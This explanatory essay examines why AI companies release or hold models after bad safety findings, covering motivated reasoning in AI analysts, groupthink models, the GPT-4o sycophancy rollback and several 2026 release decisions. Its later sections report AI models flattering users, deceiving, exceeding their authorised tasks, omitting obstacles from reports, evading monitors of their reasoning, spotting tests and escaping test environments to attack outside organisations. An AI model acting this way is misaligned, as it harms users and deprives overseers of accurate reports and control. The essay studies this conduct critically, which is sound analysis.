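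In the medical task, each agent analysed 20,000 invented health records and decided whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The files described the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". All four agents had rated alcohol beforehand as a likely cause and vaccination as an unlikely one. The exposure in the data was harmful, and a correct analysis showed that it multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.8 or 1.9. Adjusting for follow-up visits and medication, which came after the exposure, was a tempting mistake that hid some or all of the harm.

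Three of the agents consistently found harm when the files labeled the exposure as alcohol, but not when they labeled it as vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8, which had rated harm from vaccination as unlikely, preferred the mistaken analysis in 66% of the vaccination runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. After first running the correct analysis, it issued an average of 4.5 further commands in the vaccination runs and 1.1 in the alcohol runs.

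Yang then reversed the data, so that the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. Gemini 3.5 Flash now preferred the mistaken analysis in 12% of the alcohol runs and GLM-5.2 in 20%, but neither preferred it in any vaccination run. A fixed view of how alcohol and vaccines affect the body would not easily explain the switch. Yang calls the result suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which seems about right, because Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the mistake under both labels in the reversed data.

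GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the mistaken analysis, and its yes-or-no answers changed with the description only in the election task. Clearer instructions also helped. GLM-5.2 found harm in every alcohol run but in 12% of the original vaccination runs. The vaccination figure rose to 28% when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 46% when they also identified which measurements came after the exposure.

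Yang did not ask the agents to summarise safety tests, and their expectations of a new AI model might lead them to exaggerate a danger as easily as to understate it. But a company's preferences could influence a summary through the way its instructions describe the model. An agent might analyse the same failures differently if the instructions call the model "our next release" instead of "a model under investigation". A company could check this simply by having an agent summarise the same results under each description.

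Even a summariser who reasons perfectly can mislead a leader by reporting only a conclusion. Suppose an agent or a manager puts the probability that a model is unsafe at 0.04, sees a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 and correctly raises the estimate to 0.14. They report that the model is probably safe. The careful leader mistakes this for a clean test result and lowers their own estimate from 0.10 to 0.03, when the flag should have raised it to 0.31. The summary should give the test result separately from the writer's opinion of the model.

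### What people say aloud: the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. During the televised hearings that followed, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated how cold affected the rubber. Kroll and colleagues point out that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of the danger.

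On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching at temperatures below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers did this to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or that the engineers still objected.

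The engineers stated their objection clearly to people who had already made their own preference clear, and it went no further. The most senior officials never received the warning, so their disposition can hardly explain how it was weighed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 account Kroll and colleagues draw on, described a slower process she called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, but the shuttles had come home safely, and the organisation came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan blamed ordinary routines and pressures more than any deliberate gamble. On her account, the warning had lost much of its force long before that evening, similar to how near-misses reassured participants in the NASA experiments described earlier.

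Executives at an AI company may be closer to the evidence than NASA's senior officials were, since they can often try the model themselves. Thiokol was also a separate company with a contract to protect, so it may be more like an outside firm paid to test models than like an AI company's own staff. But an employee who hopes for promotion has something to protect too. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which technology workers who raised ethical concerns did so at personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

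### How denial spreads from leaders to staff

Fear can explain why people who believe a warning keep it to themselves. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) offers an economic model of how they might stop believing it. Everyone on a joint project sees the same bad news, and each person either accepts it or denies it by ignoring it, forgetting it or explaining it away. Those who accept it can stop putting effort into a bad project, while those who deny it continue the mistake but can feel hopeful until the results arrive.

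Whether people accept or deny bad news depends on what their colleagues do. If colleagues ignore a warning and press on with a harmful project, anyone who takes the warning seriously has to expect the resulting damage. This makes the news more painful to face, so denial spreads. If the project would still do some good despite the bad news, colleagues who press on make the future look better, which makes the news easier to accept and limits the spread of denial.

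In the simplest version of the model, shared realism and shared denial can both sustain themselves if

(1 − q)(H − L) < d(−L)

Here H is the value of carrying on after good news, L is its value after bad news, q is the chance of good news, and d is the share of each person's outcome that depends on other people. In words, the harm each person suffers from colleagues' denial must outweigh the basic appeal of believing the news was good. Even then, both outcomes are possible only if people care moderately about feeling hopeful. People who hardly care will face the news, and people who care a great deal will deny it, whatever their colleagues do.

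Suppose carrying on is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, good news has a 90% chance, and 80% of each person's outcome depends on others. The left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is less than the right side, 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. If carrying on after bad news were worth −1 instead, the left side would be 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 and the right side 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the condition would fail.

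The table shows how well an employee in the first example does after bad news. It adds the assumptions that effort lowers the employee's payoff by 1 and that feelings about the future count a quarter as much as the outcome itself.

| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee faces the news | 0 | −10 |
| Employee denies it | −0.5 | −9 |

An employee does best by copying colleagues, whether they face bad news or ignore it. Everyone would be better off if they all faced it, but nobody gains by being the only one to do so.

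In a hierarchy, a chief executive's mistake can ruin an employee's prospects, but one employee's mistake barely affects the chief executive's. Employees therefore have a much stronger reason to copy the leader's attitude than the leader has to copy theirs. Bénabou concludes that subordinates "in effect take their beliefs from the leader". Realism spreads in the same way if the leader is willing to face bad news.

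If he is right, a leader's disposition could change an adverse result before anyone writes it down. Testers would sincerely think the result was less serious, even if they had no wish to flatter the leader and no fear for their jobs. An anonymous reporting line would not help much, since there would be little dissent to report. The disposition in the model is a strong wish to feel hopeful about the future, which differs from dispositional optimism, though a leader may well have both.

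Bénabou expects collective denial mostly in ventures that use new and complex technology, usually bring good returns and carry a small chance of disaster. AI companies fit this description closely. He also expects it where people cannot easily leave. This fits AI companies less well because experienced researchers can find other jobs, although shares in the company may keep them there. He adds that the same "can-do" optimism may help a young business and endanger a larger one with more at stake.

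The model includes only losses that people on the project bear. If an unsafe AI system would mainly hurt outsiders, its developers would have less reason to avoid thinking about the danger. A catastrophe that threatened everyone, including the staff, would fit the model better. Even then, worse news can either shock a group out of denial or deepen that denial.

Direct evidence is limited. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm, and relied on case studies and investigators' reports. He also cited research on the American housing bubble, in which managers who packaged mortgages for investors were more likely than outside lawyers and analysts to buy a home at the peak. The managers seem to have believed in the market themselves, but this does not show that they got the belief from their bosses.

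### What AI company staff said in 2026

In November 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI complained about their executives. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some interviewees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

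OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. It also argued that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the article included no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

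With so many sources, Mills was probably not reporting one person's grievance. But readers cannot tell how senior the sources were, how many worked at each company or whether they had seen what the executives saw. Worried people also have more reason to speak to a journalist than satisfied ones. The article does not identify a test result that executives failed to receive or refused to believe, so "out of touch" could mean that executives never received the warnings, discounted them or accepted more risk than their staff would.

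Some of the sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. If so, a finding may change before any employee sees it, and testers and executives would both be too confident for reasons unrelated to their dispositions.

Jacob Coxon, who researched AI training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard them "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct.

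According to Fortune (2026), Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He too was speaking from his own experience, and he was describing the general danger of AI more than any one test. If he is right about Anthropic, its leaders need a reason to believe that holding a model back would make the world safer more than they need better reports.

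## AI releases that went ahead or were held after bad findings

AI companies rarely explain what their leaders knew before a release and why they went ahead. The fullest explanation concerns OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Both the company and its staff have described the decision, so readers can compare their accounts.

### What OpenAI knew before it updated GPT-4o

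The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding their better responses. For this update, engineers added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

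Before the launch, the company had four kinds of evidence about the finished update.

| Evidence | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Not reliably, as OpenAI later admitted |
| Safety tests, mainly for deliberate misuse and for questions on subjects such as suicide | Nothing that blocked the launch | They did not measure it |
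| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | It measured approval, which flattery can increase |
| Hands-on use by expert staff | Some testers said that the model felt "slightly off" | Yes, but only as an impression |

OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company tested for some other misbehaviour, including deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. Testers who disliked a model's manner therefore had no formal rule to cite.

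OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update because of subjective impressions alone, when the other results were positive. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. A week later, it said this was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers.

### How the New York Times's account differs

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts agree on the order of events and on the main point, that good figures outweighed the testers' doubts, but they differ on how specific those doubts were.

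OpenAI said that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found this version off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

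Both accounts could be true. Excessive flattery is a fault of tone, and staff might discuss it on Slack without recording it as a test finding. OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But if the employees are right, "slightly off" understates what the testers noticed. Either the decision-makers heard only the milder version, as can happen when a finding passes through several people, or they heard more and OpenAI left it out of its explanation.

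The accounts also describe the user trial differently. OpenAI reported that users liked the update. Four employees added that users were more likely to come back to it daily, and according to the article, the return rate had become an important measure of success at the company. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names who made the final decision.

Some leaders had received an earlier hint of trouble. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Anyone who had read the emails had more reason to ask what the testers meant, although the emails concerned earlier versions and a product with hundreds of millions of users will always draw some strange messages.

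The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further than the Times article it summarises. It states that the team warned against the release and that management approved it to prioritise engagement. The Times article shows that the team thought the model was off and that the company went ahead because of the figures, but it does not quote any executive giving engagement as the goal.

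Two executives might point to the same chart of returning users to justify launching a flawed model. One might accept more risk for the reward of bringing people back, while the other might misread the evidence and sincerely believe that people come back because the model is good. The difference matters for working out what went wrong.

### Whether the testers' doubts should have stopped the launch

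A made-up example shows why it matters to interpret the user trial correctly. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty update as about a sound one. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the estimated probability that it is faulty should rise from 10% to 25%.

Suppose a leader treats the successful trial as a clean test result, four times as likely for a sound update as for a faulty one. The estimated probability that the update is faulty falls from 0.25 to 0.08, and the launch looks reasonable. But if the fault is sycophancy, users may prefer the faulty update because people like flattery. If they approve of 70% of sycophantic updates and 50% of sound ones, a successful trial has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 and should raise the estimate from 0.25 to 0.32. The result that reassured OpenAI may therefore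 have been weak evidence of the problem its testers had noticed.

A leader who was neither optimistic nor eager to launch could still make this mistake by not asking what the trial measured. The mistake is easier to make when the misleading result is welcome, but OpenAI's account cannot show whether that happened here.

It is also unclear how informative the testers' unease was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In its account, the company doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about the others. If testers feel that something is slightly off about half of all updates, a leader has good reason not to cancel a launch each time. The testers' comment probably looked less like a clear warning at the time than it does now.

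OpenAI could argue that the stakes seemed low, because it expected the update to be fairly subtle and knew it could withdraw it quickly. Lower stakes justify requiring stronger evidence before holding a release. But the company could have delayed the launch without cancelling it, spending a few days asking testers to describe the problem and then looking for it systematically. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

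### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". This suggests that he had not heard the testers' doubts or that they had not persuaded him, though a product announcement is weak evidence of his private views.

Users began complaining immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

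OpenAI responded quickly to users' complaints after responding weakly to its own testers' concerns. This was partly reasonable, because thousands of complaints are stronger evidence than a few testers' impressions. But OpenAI could have gathered that evidence before the launch instead of getting it from the public afterward.

The restored version dated from late March and was also too sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem in ChatGPT, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this included the March version. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

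Restoring the March version was a second release decision, made within days of the first. OpenAI's leaders may not have believed that the April update had a serious problem when they released it. But they already knew that the March version was sycophantic to some degree, and decided that its benefits justified keeping it. Better tests might have changed the first decision, but probably not the second.

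The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cover several versions of the chatbot and cannot be attributed to an update that was available for less than a week. But they suggest that sycophancy was a more serious fault than it seemed when people were annoyed by the flattery, and that keeping a milder form of it may have done a lot of harm.

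In its explanation, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
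- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches because of impressions that nobody can quantify is the most relevant one here, since it removes the argument that OpenAI used in April. It sets no threshold for how strong an impression must be, so a leader who wants to launch can still decide that "slightly off" is not enough.

OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure over the safer behaviour again. In August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

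### Warnings about how OpenAI ran its tests

A later dispute at OpenAI was about the tests themselves. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, September 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

According to the full article, carried by DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. OpenAI's models later got out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

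The employees were warning about test conditions and had no adverse evaluation result showing that a particular model was dangerous. But poor monitoring, like withheld findings, makes any later clean result less reassuring.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged a need to move faster as models became more capable, and said the company had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

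The reporters saw messages between employees and executives, so the article does not rely only on people's memories. However, the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, and the article doesn't establish what else the executives knew or whether they had other reasons. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

If the account of the reply is accurate, the executives did not dispute that the monitoring was poor but argued that the schedule mattered more. This suggests a willingness to accept risk, or pressure from the launch date, more than disbelief. It would also be wrong to infer the chief executive's disposition from the reply, since employees told the reporters that Altman was not closely involved in security.

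Outside researchers at the security company Hacktron described a similar first reaction when they told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the weakness. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. People who resent bad news can still act on it, so an angry reply doesn't reliably predict what a company will do.

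### The pause before the release of GPT-6 Astra

After internal evaluations, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model had hacking abilities that its safety rules define as "critical". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its tests and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

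OpenAI delayed its Astra model but still intended to release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI also paused some training on 18 August, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was shifting resources toward safety.

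Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted days before OpenAI's second announcement that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies had different models and test results, so this does not show that either was more cautious given the same evidence. By mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower AI development, a quick change that a lasting disposition cannot easily explain.

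The finding about Astra became more serious during the pause. OpenAI had earlier said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, but by 1 September it no longer described them that way. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra would be the first model OpenAI released that met the critical threshold, meaning it could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws. Two days later, the company released it with restrictions.

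A company may pause a release because of a possible danger and then go ahead after confirming it, because the decision depends on the danger that remains after safeguards. Suppose the careful leader in the earlier example estimates a 0.31 probability that an unrestricted model will cause serious harm. If restrictions would prevent half of such harm, the probability falls to about 0.15, below the leader's cutoff of 0.20. The leader can then release the restricted model without becoming more hopeful about the model itself.

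This reasoning is sound if the estimate of the safeguards is accurate. But an optimistic leader who fully accepts that a model is dangerous might still overrate the restrictions. In this example, a leader who thinks the restrictions prevent half of the harm when they prevent only a quarter would release the model at a true probability of 0.23.

OpenAI also had a reassuring result about Astra's conduct. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the company's earlier Sol model in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour wherever outside customers let Astra use software tools, and this monitoring took significant computing power.

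Astra drew half as many flags as Sol, which is an improvement, but Sol was a poor standard for comparison because it had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The number of incidents also depends on how much people use the model. If customers used Astra for twice as many tasks as Sol, it would cause as many serious incidents even at half the rate.

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company fixed these flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

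OpenAI's leaders looked for bad news and acted on it, but the company also decided for itself when it had done enough. METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relied on in practice, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

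### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Its researchers had raised concerns after internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the authorised task without first asking the user.

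Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work to users. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain told The Wall Street Journal the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not identify the evaluations or give the scores.

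The leaders also had good news about the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. These strengths may be connected with the faults, since a model that works harder to get past obstacles may also be quicker to get past a limit the user set. Jain said that safety involves a trade-off and that the right balance is hard to find.

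This decision looks very different from the one about GPT-4o. Developers were pleased with both models on most measures, and both had a fault in their behaviour, but in 2026 the fault was enough to stop the launch. That is consistent with OpenAI's promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. However, GPT-6.1 Astra had measurably worse results on two evaluations, so this case did not test OpenAI's harder promise to stop a launch when testers are uneasy even though the figures look good.

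Withholding the model hurt OpenAI, especially a day before its annual developer conference. But the company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and could use the delay to find the cause of the problem and improve the underlying model, so even a leader who usually accepted a lot of risk might have chosen to wait. OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny after the summer's incidents, which might have made any leader more careful.

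OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasised better results on demanding work at a lower cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

GPT-6.2 Astra had some adverse results too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main ones from the system card, OpenAI's published account of its safety tests. The model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to talk into breaking its rules, and adjusted its refusals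 of high-risk requests in response.

Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have accepted GPT-6.2 because its reporting fault was much milder, because the model stayed within its authority, or because stronger safeguards made up for the fault. Without comparable scores for the two models, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 was clearly safer or OpenAI had become more willing to release.

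OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the version customers already had. A rule that a new model must be roughly as safe as the last one is practical, but small declines can add up. If each release misbehaved 5% more often than the one before, which might pass as "similar", the rate of misbehavior would be about 63% higher ten releases later.

Mowshowitz goes further and argues that similar scores are a sign of decline. He thought that GPT-6 Astra already behaved badly, and he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models get better at spotting them. He is an outspoken critic, though he credits OpenAI with reporting several of these problems plainly. His argument about the scores is convincing, though limited, because there are signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised more of its tests.

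### Delays without a published finding

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disclosed another delay in September 2026, writing on X that Meta had put off shipping Muse "for several months" to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), which reproduces the post, calls Muse a model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad* (2026) describes it as a personal AI agent.

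Zuckerberg did not mention an adverse evaluation result. Meta might have delayed Muse because it failed a test, because engineers had not finished the safeguards or because testing took longer than planned. He also had a reason to publicise the delay, since he was arguing that companies could slow down when necessary without an industry-wide agreement. The delay shows that Meta put safety work ahead of an earlier launch, but not how its leaders respond to a bad result.

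He argued that developers have a strong commercial incentive to take such care, since people won't want agents that ignore their wishes and developers won't want to be sued. The GPT-4o update fits this argument poorly. Users in the trial preferred the sycophantic version and returned to it more often, and public complaints came only after the launch. Many people enjoy flattery, so customers are less likely to punish it than faults they notice and dislike.

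OpenAI had made a similar announcement in July 2025, when it indefinitely postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), another machine-written summary, says the company wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, but mentions no adverse result. OpenAI released two open-weight models the following month.

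Altman delayed the open model because a company cannot take back weights once it has published them. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within about a day, so a mistake there would be limited. A leader who thought both were equally dangerous could therefore reasonably launch the update and postpone the open model. Comparing how often two leaders hold models back would be unfair unless their mistakes were equally easy to undo.

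### Why published cases are a biased sample

| Case | Bad finding or warning | Decision | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers felt that it was slightly off | Released | Users in a trial liked it | Rollback within days to a version that was also sycophantic |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | None published | Postponed | More safety tests; publication is irreversible | Released in August 2025 |
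| Monitoring of tests at OpenAI, 2026 | Two employees' warnings, not a test result | Tests continued | Models had to be ready on time, according to the employees | Models attacked outside organisations; OpenAI later tightened security |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical hacking abilities could not be ruled out | Some work paused | Stricter security needed | Released with restrictions in September |
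| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deceptive; exceeded its authority | Shelved | Did not meet the company's bar | GPT-6.2 replaced it in November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | More likely to omit obstacles from its reports; harder to monitor in some tests | Released | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests; stronger safeguards | On sale |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | None published | Delayed for several months | Safety and security work | Zuckerberg cited it as an example to other companies |

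The table contains more delays than launches, but this is weak evidence of how AI leaders usually respond to bad results. A company has little reason to discuss a worrying test if it released the model and had no trouble afterwards, whereas it can earn praise by announcing that it held a model back. Many other delays probably go unreported because nobody outside the company knew the original launch date.

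Suppose leaders across the industry receive 100 adverse results, release the model in 60 cases and hold it in 40. Six of the 60 releases cause visible trouble, and reporters find out about the earlier warnings. Companies announce 20 of the 40 holds. The public then knows of 26 cases, and 77% of them are holds, although leaders held only 40% of the models.

In this example, 54 of the 60 releases caused no visible trouble, but every publicised release ended badly. Readers who see only the publicised cases might therefore conclude that ignoring a bad result nearly always leads to disaster. Some of the 54 may have been lucky escapes and others good decisions, but readers cannot tell which from the publicised cases.

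Hindsight also affects what counts as a bad finding. If users had loved the GPT-4o update, its testers' remark would probably have stayed internal, and nobody would now describe the launch as overriding a warning. Researchers who start with failures and look back for warnings will almost always find some, because any large product team has members with doubts.

All but one of these cases come from OpenAI. According to the Times, it has had more known incidents of troubling behaviour by its models than other developers. It also attracts more press attention and has published unusually frank explanations of some of its mistakes. A company with fewer entries in a table like this may be more careful, or it may have disclosed less.

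The stated reasons are biased as well. Companies announce most delays themselves and describe them as responsible choices. Reporters often learn about questionable launches from employees who opposed them and who may not know everything the executives considered. Published reasons therefore tend to make leaders look more cautious than they are when they hold a model, and more reckless than they are when they release one.

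## Personality, incentives, competition or weak evidence

A company's decision to launch a model after a bad test result is weak evidence about its leader's character. The leader may be an optimist, but may also stand to make money from the launch, fear losing to a competitor or know too little about the danger. The result may also be too weak to justify a delay. These explanations differ in what would change the decision.

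| Explanation | What should change the decision | What should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | A new chief executive who faces the same incentives, rivals and evidence | New pay or market pressure under the same chief executive |
| Pay and revenue | A contract that makes the chief executive share the losses | A new chief executive on the old contract |
| Competition | A rival's delay, or an agreement that binds all developers | A new chief executive in the same race |
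| Unfamiliarity with the risk | A clear explanation of the danger, or a leader who already understands it | New pay or market pressure |
| Weak evidence | A more reliable test | A new chief executive, contract or rival |

These causes are usually hard to separate in real decisions. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under the same chief executive, so a lasting disposition alone cannot explain the difference. But the test results, the stakes and the public scrutiny had all changed between the two decisions.

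### Pay that rewards success more than it punishes failure

Stock options pay an executive when the company's shares rise and cost nothing when they fall, because the executive can decline to buy. Suppose a chief executive owns one share, which would gain G after a safe launch and lose 4G after an unsafe one. The release cutoff is a 0.20 chance of an unsafe launch. Now the board adds an option to buy another share at today's price. A safe launch earns 2G, while an unsafe one still costs only 4G, so the cutoff rises to 0.33. The careful leader in the earlier example, who put the danger at 0.31, would now release the model without changing that estimate.

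Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) argued in *Throwing caution to the wind* that stock options make chief executives less cautious, which leads to more product safety problems. They studied 386 chief executives of public companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011, according to a university release of the same title (Gilroy, 2015). They measured the share of each executive's pay that came as options over two years, then checked for recalls in the following year. The companies made food, drinks, personal care products, medicines and medical devices (Morgenson, 2015, *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*). The researchers counted only recalls of products that could harm someone's health.

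Companies that paid more in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. Chandler's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay raises the probability of a recall by 35%. If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a company with a 20% chance of a recall would then have a 27% chance. NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, a summary of the study, mentions earlier research in which option-heavy pay led to big losses more often than to big gains.

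The contract can explain all of this without personality. But boards don't assign contracts at random. A board that wants fast growth might hire a bold leader and also pay that leader in options, which would make the effect of options look larger than it is. Boards might also give options to leaders they consider too timid, which would hide some of the effect. Industry matters too. In figures that Morgenson quotes, 84% of chief executives at health care companies received options, compared with 67% of top managers at consumer goods manufacturers, and the two kinds of product fail in different ways.

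The link between options and recalls was strongest for chief executives who were new to the job and almost absent for founders. Similar contracts therefore affected people differently, which could reflect either personality or incentives. Gilroy reports the researchers' suggestion that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Morgenson points out that founders and long-serving executives also have more to lose, because they generally own many shares and have tied their reputations to the company. Several large AI developers are run by founders, who may respond less to options than hired chief executives would.

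### Why new chief executives recall more products

A new chief executive may have a different disposition from the last one but also faces different incentives, so a replacement does not isolate the effect of disposition. Mayo, Ball and Mills (2022), in *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry*, followed 125 public companies from 1992 to 2016, during which they had 307 new chief executives and 584 voluntary recalls. Recalls were 77% more likely in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later, according to a 2021 Indiana University news release, *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls*.

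Mayo and colleagues think a new chief executive can blame faulty products on their predecessor, while a long-serving one has to take the blame. Two further findings support this explanation. The early rise in recalls was larger when the company had forced the predecessor out, and the later fall was steeper for recalls that the company had more freedom to avoid. Mayo and colleagues have no data on whether executives do this consciously.

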